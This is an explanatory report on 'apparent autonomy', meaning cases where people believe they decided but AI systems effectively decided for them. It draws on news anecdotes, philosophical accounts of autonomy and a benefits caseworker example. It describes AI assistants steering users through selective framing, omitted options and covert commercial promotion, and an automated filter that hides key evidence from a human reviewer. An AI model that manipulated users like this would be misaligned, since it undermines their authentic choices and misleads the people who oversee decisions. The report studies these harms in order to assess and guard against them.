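# Apparent autonomy: how to tell whether people decide or AI systems decide for them

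## What it means to decide for yourself, and to only seem to

Personal autonomy is a person's effective capacity to govern their own life by beliefs, values and reasons that are their own. Other people can undermine it through pressure or deceit, sometimes without the person finding out. AI systems have created new ways to undermine it. People discuss private choices with chatbots, approve software recommendations at work, and delegate tasks such as buying or negotiating to AI agents (systems that take actions for a user). Someone who does any of this can have only apparent autonomy, which means they believe they decided when, by a stated standard, they did not. To say that an AI system "made" the decision means only that its output settled what happened, whether or not the system intended it.

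A man might end a relationship with a text message that a chatbot wrote, then later tell a friend, "I decided to end it." La Nación's *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* describes an artist's confession box for "AI secrets" in a San Francisco park, where one passerby wrote, "I had AI write my breakup text."

Whether the man's claim is true depends on how much he had decided before he used the chatbot, and how much he could still have changed afterwards. The wording of the message doesn't settle it. People have long sent pre-printed birthday cards and other people's poems, and few would doubt that the affection was the sender's own.

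Patrick, a Yale student in CNN's *Gen Z is outsourcing hard conversations to AI* (2026), had been on one blind date and wanted to tell the woman where he stood. He tried to write down his thoughts, described the situation and his feelings to ChatGPT, and sent a six-paragraph text that was "mostly copy and paste", plus an emoji. If Patrick says he decided, he is probably right. The message may have conveyed his decision badly, since the woman couldn't tell whether he wanted to be friends, but that doesn't mean ChatGPT made the decision for him.

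Unlike Patrick, Ben, in Bustle's *ChatGPT Encouraged My Partner To Break Up With Me*, had not reached an answer before he consulted the chatbot. For nearly two months he discussed with ChatGPT whether he was attracted to his girlfriend and whether he loved her. As she recalls the log, one reply advised him to consider ending the relationship. When she confronted him, he blamed "relationship anxiety" and said he hadn't meant it, but the couple split up for good a few months later. The story doesn't show whose decision that was. Ben may have had the doubts all along and used the chatbot to air them, or two months of agreeable replies may have turned a passing worry into a firm conclusion. He may not be able to tell which, and typing the final message himself would not have helped him find out.

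### The parts of autonomy

The philosopher Carina Prunkl noticed that policy documents on AI all include a commitment to protect autonomy but make quite different recommendations. Some recommend banning manipulation, and others recommend that people keep control over automated systems. Her paper *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (2022) explains these differences by dividing autonomy into two parts.

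Authenticity concerns whether a person's beliefs and values are their own or the product of distorting influence. Manipulation and deception damage it. A milder process that philosophers call adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want whatever is on offer, can damage it too. A listener who hears only what a recommendation algorithm selects may develop tastes that fit the selection, even if no one has lied to them.

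Agency concerns whether a person has meaningful options and can act on their beliefs and values. Prunkl's examples include a racially biased algorithm that keeps patients from getting health care. Those patients know what they want, and the wish is their own, but they can't act on it. Ben, by contrast, was free to stay or go, so he had agency, but it is an open question whether his choice was authentic. Problems of agency and authenticity need different remedies. For example, a rule against online manipulation doesn't help a passenger who cannot override a driverless car.

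A person also needs decision competence, which is the understanding, planning and self-control it takes to make and carry out a given decision. A borrower who can't work out how a variable interest rate would affect the monthly payments lacks the understanding. Someone who means to wait until morning before sending an angry message, but sends it that night anyway, lacks self-control that night.

Prunkl's 2022 paper lists the loss of competence as a threat to agency, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), on which Prunkl was a lead writer, treats competence as underlying both parts of autonomy. The later arrangement is more useful to an assessor because the borrower's confusion impairs the judgment itself as well as the ability to act on it. An assessor who classed that confusion under agency alone would miss the damage to judgment.

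In this report, "agency" refers to the person's agency, even when an AI agent is acting. Engineers also use "autonomy" to describe machines. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. A machine can have more autonomy in this sense without leaving the person with less. For example, a driverless taxi gives someone who cannot drive more freedom of movement, even though they do not steer it.

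### Deciding, and believing that you decide

Apparent autonomy involves two separate facts: whether the person decides, and whether they believe they do. Crossing them gives four cells.

| | The person believes they decided | The person believes they did not |
|---|---|---|
| The person decided | Autonomy, correctly recognised. A student makes up his mind after a date and has a chatbot word the message. | A disowned decision. A manager sets the cut-off score in a hiring filter and sincerely blames the software for the rejections. |
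| The person did not decide | Apparent autonomy. A man brings a chatbot a passing doubt, leaves with a verdict that its replies supplied, and remembers it as his own conclusion. | Delegation, or an openly felt loss of control. A traveller has an assistant choose the hotel; a judge feels unable to depart from a risk score. |

The closest published match to this distinction is in *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction. It separates material autonomy (real decision-making authority and the practical capacity to use it) from perceived autonomy (the subjective sense of meaningful freedom). The match is loose because a person can have full authority and still base a decision on beliefs that someone planted.

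Placing a case in a row requires a standard for when a decision is a person's own. Philosophers have several. Some depend on what the person would endorse on reflection, and some on what the person values. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no consensus definition of autonomy for people working with AI, and give this as one reason AI's effects are hard to evaluate. A finding of apparent autonomy therefore always depends on the standard used. Apparent autonomy also comes in degrees, because a person may decide the aim of a decision and little else.

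A disowned decision is the reverse of apparent autonomy, because a person credits an AI with a decision they helped make. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a set of studies of AI companions that can act unprompted, describes a user who had scheduled her companion's wake-ups and credited the companion with what it did next. She was partly right, since the schedule left some choices to the model. But her settings and the developers' prompts and defaults also shaped what it did, and users may come to see such joint results as the AI's own decisions.

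The bottom right cell holds two conditions that an assessor should distinguish from apparent autonomy and from each other. One is delegation, which means knowingly handing a decision to someone or something else, within limits one has set. A boyfriend in CNN's *Her boyfriend is addicted to AI, and it's ruining their relationship* had ChatGPT plan a whole anniversary. When the couple reached a restaurant that had closed months earlier, he blamed ChatGPT. He may have been careless about limits and checks, but he knew who had planned the day, which his girlfriend learned only then. Deferring to a machine is also not a harm in itself. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) counts deference as disempowering only where it leads to false beliefs, or to judgments or actions that don't fit the person's values.

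Hertie School's *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem* gives the example of a judge who feels pressure to conform to an AI risk assessment. Like the boyfriend, the judge knows that something else is deciding, but the judge may not have chosen the arrangement and may have no easy way out of it. The judge needs real authority to depart from the assessment, while someone who delegates needs assurance that the system stays within the limits they set.

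Some users of recommender systems told researchers that they felt a "puppet master" was controlling them. *AI-Mediated Self* classifies this as an illusion of freedom, but people who complain of a puppet master have at least partly seen through the illusion, so they are closer to the pressured judge. A questionnaire that asks "Did you make this decision yourself?" can't distinguish apparent autonomy from real autonomy, because people with either will say yes. Only the delegator and the pressured judge will say no.

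### Three routes to apparent autonomy

An AI system can leave someone free to choose yet determine their choice by shaping what they understand. Sharma and colleagues imagine a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. If a chatbot leads the person to think the site is degraded scrubland, they may reason soundly from that belief and their own values to a conclusion they would otherwise have rejected.

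An AI system can steer a person's decision without saying anything false. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes "stealth influence" that works through framing, the order in which options appear, and emotional tone. One option is made to seem the caring one, and gentle repetition makes it feel like the user's own idea. Users don't guard against this because they experience the system as non-coercive. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, draws on earlier design research to make a similar point, that people under hidden influence think their behaviour comes from within themselves. Introspection is therefore a poor check, because a man who has been steered into believing his relationship is over will find, when he asks himself, that he does believe it.

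A person can also read the AI's output and have the final say, yet only seem to decide, because they cannot tell a good output from a bad one. They may never have had this skill, or they may have lost it by relying on the system. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) explains why this lack of skill can stay hidden. Most tools give some sign when they fail. For example, a radiologist running an MRI scan can see that a patient has stopped holding their breath, knows the image will be inaccurate, and pauses the scan. AI systems mostly lack such signals, and they can give a wrong answer with a high confidence rating.

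Buijsman and colleagues connect this to metacognition, people's ability to monitor their own thinking. Doubt normally prompts a person to slow down and look again. When nothing triggers doubt, the work feels easy, and the person carries on while their decisions drift away from what they wanted. They still read and click "approve", so they still feel that they are deciding. They lack the metacognitive skill they would need to notice the problem.

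Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Buijsman and colleagues allow that a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may be no worse off if they produce better code with the assistant. Sharma and colleagues say much the same about people who have satellite navigation and can't steer by the stars. A loss leads to apparent autonomy when it takes away something the person needs to judge the decision in front of them.

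In the remaining and plainest route, the AI makes the decision. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, describes how a person gives an AI agent an end goal and some constraints, and the agent works out how to reach the goal and carries out the plan. This is often why agents are useful, since a driverless taxi would be little help if passengers had to specify every turn. But the agent's plan can include choices that people would want to make themselves. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a family holiday under a certain price, and it picks the city, the dates and a non-refundable fare. They have delegated those choices if they know they left them open, but if they never realised they could choose between refundable and non-refundable fares, and would say that they chose the booking, their autonomy over the type of fare is only apparent.

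The result usually matches the request, and the screen doesn't show the discarded options, so little prompts users to look again. Interfaces can make this worse. *A Life of Its Own* found that users cannot tell from conversation which restraints on a companion the code guarantees, which depend on the model, and which are absent by default. People can also hand over decisions slowly and without an agent. In what Xu and colleagues call substitution, a user stops formulating her own reasons, tolerating indecision, and consulting people who might disagree. Each step is a small and perhaps knowing delegation, but she may never have agreed to delegate so much overall.

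Any of these routes may or may not have a person behind it. Prunkl's later article, *Human Autonomy at Risk?* (2024), distinguishes AI systems that serve as tools from AI systems in an agent's role. In Facebook's "emotional contagion" experiment, researchers adjusted what users saw to shift their moods. The software was a tool, since the researchers chose both the aim and the method. YouTube's recommendation algorithm was closer to an agent's role. Its operators wanted it to show relevant videos and used viewing time as the measure, and the algorithm came to hold viewers by recommending ever more extreme videos, a method nobody had specified. But the company profited from the result and tolerated it, so the algorithm was also a tool. Prunkl treats the two roles as aspects of a system's use rather than as separate categories. Finding no manipulator does not show that a user's beliefs were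 free of distortion.

### Why the mistake matters

Responsibility usually follows autonomy. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) points to criminal law, where defences such as insanity assume that a person who is not fully autonomous is not fully responsible. People with only apparent autonomy won't raise a similar defence, because they think the decision was theirs. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) argues that observers also shift responsibility onto the human member of a human-AI team, because they see the AI as less autonomous. A loan officer could then take full blame for a refusal she had no means of checking. Some of that blame may be fair if she could have learned to check and didn't.

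*Knowledge Isn't Power* argues that a user's agreement, however well informed, is not consent if the decision was never truly theirs. Xu and colleagues add that firmness and satisfaction do not show that a decision is someone's own, because a person under coercion may state a decision firmly and a person who has gradually outsourced their judgment may be entirely satisfied. They would look instead at how the decision came about: whether the person had real alternatives, whether the reasons were their own, and whether they could have disagreed.

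Someone who mistakenly believes that they are deciding for themselves has no reason to change anything, so the same influence can affect their later decisions too. By contrast, a judge who resents a risk score can protest, and a traveller who dislikes the assistant's hotels can go back to choosing their own. Some people do notice the influence, but too late to prevent its effects. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent messages that an AI had drafted and disowned them after the recipient had read them, with phrases like "it wasn't me".

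## Choosing a standard for when a decision is a person's own

Users who said "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent were applying some standard for what counts as their own, even if they couldn't have stated it. An assessor has to state a standard before looking at the evidence, because the same facts can make a decision count as the person's own under one standard but not under another.

Suppose that Ruth, a teacher, spends three months telling an AI assistant how tired she is of her job. The assistant steers her towards a new career by presenting her complaints as signs that she has outgrown teaching, bringing up data analysis long before she does, and hardly mentioning that she could move to another school or work fewer hours. Nothing it says is false. Ruth resigns, enrols on a data course, and tells her friends that she thought it through and made up her own mind.

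### Standards about the person's attitudes

People have desires about their own desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but also wishes the craving would go away. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used this fact to explain what it is to act of one's own free will, and others have since used his explanation as a standard for autonomy. It centers on the second-order volition, which is a wish to be moved to act by a particular desire. Frankfurt gives the example of two drug addicts, and Scanlon explains how they differ. The unwilling addict wishes that some other desire would win, so he acts unfreely when he takes the drug. The willing addict is content to act on his craving, so he acts freely, although it is only a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him.

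Ruth wants to be an analyst and is glad that this wish won out, so by Frankfurt's standard she decided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), accounts of this kind place no conditions on the origin of a higher attitude such as Ruth's gladness, which need not be especially rational or well informed. This is a serious weakness here, because an assistant that talked Ruth into the wish could also have talked her into being glad of it, and she would still meet the standard.

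The usual philosophical phrase, "identifying with" a desire, is also ambiguous, as Christman points out in his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). It can mean admitting that a desire is part of oneself, but then an addict can identify with a craving he hates. It can also mean approving of the desire, but then people lose their autonomy over every trait they aren't proud of.

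Gerald Dworkin added a condition on how the endorsement comes about. On his account, as Vice (1999) describes it in *Personal Autonomy*, a person must identify with her beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection, and no influence may make that identification "in some way alien to the individual". Hypnosis and subliminal messages are obvious examples of such influence. Dworkin called its absence procedural independence.

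Ruth's case is less obvious. Three months of selective framing is a bit like a subliminal message, since she didn't notice it, and a bit like having an enthusiastic friend. An assessor who applies Dworkin's condition has to decide which it resembles more, and the word "alien" doesn't help much. Another problem, Vice argues, is that some people meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still plainly lack autonomy. The condition does suit an assessor who wants to stay neutral about how people should live. Reath (1998) explains in *Autonomy, ethical* that on an approach like this, any values are compatible with autonomy if the person accepts them on her own. Ruth could then have left teaching to become a nun or a professional gambler, and either choice could count as autonomous.

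John Christman's standard largely lets a person judge for herself which influences are alien. In his 1991 version, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her self-reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception. Mele noticed that the rationality requirement covered only her reflection on how the desire developed. Christman told him he wanted it to cover her present state as well.

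The 2009 version, which Quante (2012) examines in *Autonomous by default*, no longer refers to resistance. It first requires competence, meaning that the person can act effectively on the value or commitment in question and reflect on it critically. The value is authentically hers if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it at length, in a variety of conditions, knowing how she came to hold it and with nothing distorting her reflection. Christman defines feeling alienated from a value as feeling and judging that it can't be part of an acceptable story of one's life.

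Ruth would not have to applaud her plan for it to pass. Someone could show her the chat log and explain what the replies left out. The plan is hers if she then says that the assistant pushed her towards something she had half wanted since university, but not if she can't recognise herself as someone who wanted this. Prunkl recommends Christman's account for AI because watching what users do can't establish whether a system manipulated them. Someone has to give users the chance to reflect and find out whether they endorse their decisions. The endorsement test does this by asking whether a person still stands by a decision after learning how it came about and reflecting on it. Running the test on real people raises practical problems.

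Quante objects that "alienation" is as ambiguous as "identification" was. If mild unease counts as alienation, hardly anyone is autonomous about anything. If only deep alienation counts, almost no one fails the standard without a breakdown in their sense of who they are, and Ruth would pass almost however the assistant had treated her. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman conceded that hypothetical tests are awkward because accidents can affect what a person would have said. He also noted that someone might love being able to play the piano and hate how their crotchety old teacher taught them. Ruth could likewise be furious with the assistant and keep the plan. The later wording handles such cases better because the test is whether she is alienated from the plan, given its history, and not whether she would have resisted the history.

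Alfred Mele's best-known cases challenge any standard based only on a person's present attitudes. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he imagines Ann, a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it, and Beth, an equally talented colleague who has thought hard about her life and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants more output, so he hires brainwashers who give Beth Ann's values overnight without her knowledge. Beth now endorses her new life as fully as Ann endorses hers, and the two women match in every attitude relevant to Frankfurt's standard. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's own ability to assess and revise her values.

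The assessor must therefore ask whether the assistant changed Ruth's mind by engaging her judgment or by bypassing it. Looking up salaries, arguing back and sitting in on a class would each suggest that she used her judgment, while a slow shift with no argument she can recall would suggest that the assistant bypassed it.

But implanting a desire doesn't always matter much. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses Mele's later example of Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes subliminal "snack" messages at him, which give him an extra, resistible urge about once a day. He gives in about 5% of the time, so he eats roughly nine snacks. Mele thinks it implausible that Carl's responsibility for them depends on whether the urges arose normally or came from the manipulator. Mele reaches firm verdicts on Beth and Carl, but his cases give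 much less guidance on Ruth, who falls somewhere between them.

### Standards about the person's circumstances

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous person must also have an adequate range of options. He imagines a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live on, whose only choices are trivial ones, such as when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. He also imagines a woman who shares a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her, so every choice she makes is about survival. Both may think clearly and know what they want, but they lack options that would let them shape their lives.

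Ruth is far better off than either, because other schools exist and some would let her work three days a week, but she may not have known this. Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) warn in *Safeguarding Autonomy* that users can come to believe that a system's outputs are the only options. An assessor using Raz's standard should therefore count the options Ruth knew about as well as those that existed. Even then, there is no agreed threshold for "adequate" options. The options requirement also isn't enough by itself, because an assistant could show Ruth twenty careers and still steer her to one. Raz also requires independence from coercion and manipulation.

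Relational accounts, which Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar did most to establish, start from the fact that people become able to govern themselves through other people. Some of these accounts treat good relationships as a cause of autonomy, and others treat them as part of what autonomy is. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) takes the second, stronger view. It argues that autonomy partly consists of self-respect and respect from others, and that people who keep hearing that they can't run their own lives may come to believe it.

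By this standard, the chat log is only part of the evidence. An assessor would also want to know whether Ruth trusted her own judgment more or less after the three months, and whether she still talked to anyone who might disagree with her. The assessor could conclude that the assistant had increased her autonomy. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, argue that when someone's relationships are oppressive, a machine built to prompt reflection can improve their autonomy. If Ruth's family had taught her that women belong in classrooms and not in technical jobs, some relational theorists would say that her wish to teach was the less autonomous one, even if she sincerely endorsed it.

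That verdict shows the risk in the approach. Christman warns in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a standard that disqualifies some choices because of their content may end up reserving autonomy for lives the theorist approves of. Freyenhagen replies in *Autonomy's Substance* that, at least in liberal societies, what matters is whether reasonable people could accept the values a standard implies. An assessor who accepts this reply should at least write those values down. Recognition by others can't be strictly necessary either. Christman mentions runaway slaves who kept trusting themselves while everyone around them denied that they could decide anything.

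### When the assistant also shaped the reflection

Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman all rely on the person's reflection, and Ruth did much of her reflecting with the assistant. Suppose she learned from it to judge jobs by "personal growth" and now endorses the plan because it offers that. Her endorsement needs checking as much as the plan did. If she checks it by reflecting again, that reflection needs checking too, and so on without end, which philosophers call the regress problem.

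An assessor can count a person's endorsement of a plan as evidence that the plan is their own only to the extent that people who were steered would be less likely to endorse theirs. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of people who reached a plan by themselves would stand by it on reflection, but only 30% of people whom an assistant had steered would do so. If Ruth was equally likely to be in either group, her endorsement raises the chance that the plan is her own from 50% to 75%. If the assistant also shaped how people reflect, so that 85% of those it steered would stand by their plans, her endorsement raises the chance to only 51%.

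Frankfurt first tried to stop the regress inside the person by saying that it ends when she commits decisively to a desire. Gary Watson replied that this was arbitrary, and Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, records that Frankfurt came to agree that the notion was "terribly obscure". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later proposed that the person need only be satisfied with her motives, meaning that she feels no restlessness or resistance. This is a poor guide to cases like Ruth's, because a flattering and endlessly patient assistant is very good at removing restlessness.

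*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts accounts like Frankfurt's, which depend on the structure of a person's attitudes, with those of Dworkin, Christman and Mele, which depend on the process that formed them. An appeal to history stops the regress by asking how the reflection came about instead of whether a still higher reflection approves of it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal autonomy observes that it is very hard to say which kinds of reasoning confer autonomy and which undermine it without relying on the idea of autonomy itself, which would be circular. In practice, though, an AI case can be easier than the traditional ones. Nobody has a transcript of Ruth's upbringing, but there may be one of her three months with the assistant, and it would show who first mentioned data analysis and who first used the word "growth".

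Disclosure means telling Ruth that history and asking her again. This helps if the steering depended on her not noticing it. It helps less if she has already taken on the values, since she'll use them to judge what she reads. If she now prizes growth, for example, she may be grateful to whatever taught her to. Disclosure can also make her so angry at having been steered by a machine that she rejects a plan that suits her. It also relies on her knowing her own motives. Christman admits, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, that reflection tests appear to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Wakeman, in *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection*, cites psychological research indicating that people lack introspective access to their mental processes. If so, Ruth's report of why she chose the plan may be a plausible guess.

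An assessor still has to find a vantage point that the influence didn't reach. Philosophers have had difficulty finding one within the person. The same encyclopedia entry suggests that the only attitude no one could be alienated from is the desire to govern oneself, but that desire lies behind every action and so can't distinguish Ruth's good decisions from her bad ones. The assessor, however, only needs a vantage point that is independent of the assistant, not of everything. Ruth's diary from the year before would qualify, as would a long talk with a former colleague or a month without the assistant before she reflects again.

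None of these should be enough on its own to rule out that the decision is Ruth's. People are entitled to change their minds, a diary records only what she used to want, and her colleague may have reasons for wanting her to stay. But if Ruth still stands by the plan after a month away and an argument with someone who thinks it foolish, her endorsement is much better evidence that the decision is hers than one she gives in the chat window.

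### When the outcome was fixed in advance

Even if an assessor finds that Ruth would have ended up on the data course whatever she did, she may still have decided to take it. Frankfurt (1969) gave the classic argument for this in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. He argued against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise.

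In his story, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but will step in only if Jones is about to choose something else. Black can tell what Jones is about to choose, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one kind of decision and never before the other. If necessary, he'll use threats, a potion, hypnosis or direct control of Jones's brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he is as responsible as he would have been if Black had never existed.

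Ruth's story needs only a small change to match. Suppose a training company has set up the assistant to promote its data course only when a user seems inclined to stay in her old job, and the promotion always works. Ruth leans towards the course from the first day, for reasons of her own, so the promotion never starts. She would have enrolled either way, but the decision was still hers. In the original story it might not have been, because the steering helped to produce her choice.

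So a person may have made the decision even if the outcome was fixed. The assessor has to find out whether the thing that removed the alternatives also caused the choice. Frankfurt admits that this can be hard. In another of the paper's examples, a man decides to do something and then receives a threat that would have made him do it anyway. Observers may be unable to tell whether he acted on his original reasons, the threat, or both.

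Some philosophers reject the argument. Uzquiano's *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the "flicker of freedom" reply, which holds that Jones had an alternative because Black needs some early sign before he can act, and Jones could have given a different one. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that stories like this one shouldn't change the mind of anyone who thinks responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. An assessor doesn't need to settle this dispute. Being able to give a different sign doesn't help someone who wants a different career, and a critic who counts it as an alternative can still agree that Jones made the decision.

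Raz's standard gives a different result, because Jones had no real option. Frankfurt himself accepts that it isn't up to Jones which act he performs. An assessor who finds a case like this should report both that the decision was the person's own and that they had no alternative.

### If other people shape every choice

A sceptic might say that the search for a standard is mistaken. Ruth's parents and teachers shaped her wants long before the assistant did, and she chose neither them nor the language she thinks in. If outside influence makes autonomy merely apparent, then everyone's autonomy is merely apparent. Some philosophers who think that free will is incompatible with determinism come close to this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they see mind control as only a noticeable example of what is true whenever events beyond our control determine our motives.

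To be a useful standard, however, autonomy has to mean something other than freedom from influence. Prunkl notes in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI* that hardly any human would be autonomous if the word meant independence. Prunkl would rather ask whether a given dependence is legitimate and morally defensible. Christman's survey similarly separates basic autonomy, which any plausible account must grant to most adults, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches. The sceptic is right about ideal autonomy, but an assessor still needs to define "legitimate", and can do so by asking whether an influence is concealed, whether it responds to reasons, and whether the person can reverse it.

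Concealment matters because people can't discount an influence they don't know about. When a head teacher tells Ruth "I'd hate to lose you", she can allow for the obvious motive, but she can't allow for options the assistant never mentioned. Still, much of what parents pass on to children also goes unnoticed, and an open influence such as a threat can take away someone's autonomy completely.

Responsiveness to reasons is the most useful of the three. If the market for analysts collapsed, a good careers adviser would change the advice, whereas a system built to sell a course would not. It also matters whether Ruth would drop the plan if she learned that the job involved ten hours a day alone at a screen. But people can be autonomous and unreasonable. Othello is too jealous to weigh the evidence about his wife, yet he still decides for himself what he does to her. Conversely, a skilled enough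 manipulator could leave a victim perfectly responsive to reasons from then on.

To apply the reversibility standard, the assessor should ask whether Ruth could still come to doubt the plan and change her mind about it. She can't easily get her old job back, but many autonomous decisions are final. Even this standard has exceptions. Christman points out that people can't shed their native language or their upbringing, but lack autonomy over such things only if they feel deeply alienated from them.

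The reply therefore succeeds against the claim that all influences are alike. An assistant that hides alternatives, gives the same advice whatever the facts and leaves its user unable to reconsider is very different from a frank friend. The reply does not refute the view that determinism rules out autonomy, but that view gives an assessor no way to tell the assistant from the friend. The reply also doesn't provide a cut-off. The three features come in degrees and can point to different verdicts, so some cases will still be hard to judge.

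### What each standard requires an assessor to measure

Christman's condition is the best place to start in a case like Ruth's. It covers the history of her decision, leaves the verdict largely to her, and is practical for an assessor to apply. The assessor also needs to ask Mele's question about bypassing, in case her reflection is itself compromised, and Raz's question about options. Frankfurt's standard is too easy to satisfy when the influence comes from a fluent conversational partner. Relational standards are most useful when the assessor is looking at a group of users and can see a pattern in who loses confidence or contact with other people.

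Quante proposes a default and challenge structure for accounts of autonomy, in which people count as autonomous unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. This seems right for judging Ruth, who shouldn't have to prove that her life is her own, but a company that audits its own assistant has less claim to the benefit of the doubt.

| Standard | What the assessor must measure | What would suggest that Ruth did not decide |
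|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: higher-order endorsement | Whether she wants to be moved by the desire she acted on | She wishes that she didn't want the new career |
| Dworkin: procedural independence | Which influences acted on her reflection, and whether they subverted it | The assistant supplied the reasons and kept rival ones out of view |
| Christman: non-alienation | Her reaction to an accurate account of how the plan arose, in several settings and free of distortion | She reads the log and can't fit the plan into her life |
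| Mele: no bypassing | Her values before and after, and whether the change went through her own judgment | Her values shifted without any reasoning on her part |
| Raz: adequate options | The options that existed, those she knew of, and those she could afford to take | She believed that her only choices were exhaustion and data analysis |
| Mackenzie and Stoljar: relational autonomy | Her trust in her own judgment, how others treat her, and whom she can turn to | She stopped trusting her own judgment and consulted no one else |

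## Tracing who makes each part of a decision

Ruth's chat log would show that the assistant brought up data analysis and that Ruth handed in her resignation. These are different parts of one decision, and a single answer to "who decided?" would leave out that difference. An assessor should therefore split the decision into steps and find out who did what at each one.

Engineers developed this approach for cockpits and control rooms. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank put automation on a ten-level scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts and ignores the operator. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it in time. But one machine can do nearly all of one job and none of another, so a single number describes it badly. *A model for types and levels of human interaction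 with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out) and gives each its own level. A radar display that predicts collisions but leaves the controller to choose which plane turns has a high level of automation for analysis and a low level for selecting an action.

The four stages begin after someone has defined the task and end when the action is complete. That suits air traffic control, where everyone agrees that planes shouldn't collide. In decisions about people's lives, a lot depends on how someone phrased the question and whether anyone reviews the answer. Separating the listing of options from their ranking also helps. This gives seven steps: framing the question, gathering information, generating options, ranking them, choosing, executing and reviewing. Subías-Beltrán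 and colleagues use a shorter list (being informed, forming the decision space, choosing), but they also treat forming the set of options as a separate step, because people can only choose from the options presented to them.

At each step the assessor should record what the AI does, what the person does and what the person sees. The last is easy to forget, but someone who doesn't know that a filter exists can't ask what it removed. A judge whose clerk summarises the case papers can ask for the originals because she knows she is reading a summary.

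### A caseworker signs a refusal

Suppose Daniel works in a benefits office and handles Marta's claim for disability payments. Marta has a back condition that varies from day to day, and her file has 140 pages. The office's AI system prepares each case, and Daniel signs it off.

| Step | What the AI does | What Daniel does | What Daniel sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Turns the claim into "Can she walk 50 metres?", a wording the vendor chose | Nothing | The question, as a heading |
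| Gathering information | Selects 12 of the 140 pages | Reads the 12 pages | A folder called "Key evidence" and a link to the full file |
| Generating options | Offers refusal or a full award | Nothing | Two buttons |
| Ranking | Puts refusal first, with a score of 84% | Notes the score | The number, but not what produced it |
| Choosing | Preselects refusal | Clicks "Approve" | A box asking him to confirm |
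| Executing | Writes and sends the letter | Nothing | "Case closed" |
| Reviewing | Gives any later reviewer the same 12 pages and the first result | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone tells him that Marta appealed |

Marta can walk 50 metres on a good day but can't do it again for several hours. The filter dropped a physiotherapist's letter explaining this, on page 97, because it looked like a duplicate of an earlier letter from the same clinic. The benefit rules allow a one-year award followed by a fresh assessment, which would suit a condition like hers. The system doesn't offer this option because caseworkers rarely chose it in the cases the vendor used to build the system.

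Daniel reads the twelve pages, thinks about them and concludes that she doesn't qualify, which is reasonable given those pages. If someone asks who decided, he'll say he did, and he can give his reasons.

He decided, from preselected evidence, whether to accept a recommended refusal. He could have rejected it, and probably would have if the file had contained another claimant's scans. But he did not decide whether Marta was entitled to support, because other people and software had settled most of that question before he opened the case. As long as he believes he decided her entitlement, his autonomy over that question is only apparent.

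The link to the full file is of limited use if Daniel doesn't have time to read it. If he has to close 30 cases in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, he has 15 minutes for each. At a minute a page, he would need 12 minutes to read the twelve selected pages, but two hours and 20 minutes to read the whole file. An assessor should do this calculation for any reviewer who supposedly has access to everything.

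In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur, who builds AI tools in government, makes the same argument about public consultations. When thousands of people respond to a proposed law, officials may use AI to label the themes in their answers. The labels shape the story ministers hear, and so determine which policies seem reasonable to them, even though labelling looks like clerical work. According to benjosaur, a step matters if it involves a judgment that could reasonably have gone another way. Summarising a report involves this kind of judgment, unlike forwarding it to the right inbox.

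That distinction also shows why an assessor shouldn't just count the automated steps. In Daniel's case, sending the letter is a whole step but doesn't affect the outcome, while the choice of 12 pages may have decided it. Parasuraman and his co-authors were fairly comfortable with automating the gathering and analysis of information, provided that it was reliable, and more cautious about automating risky choices. That advice is sensible for radar, but in a benefits office it can put a person in Daniel's position, still making the choice but no longer doing most of the gathering and analysis it depends on.

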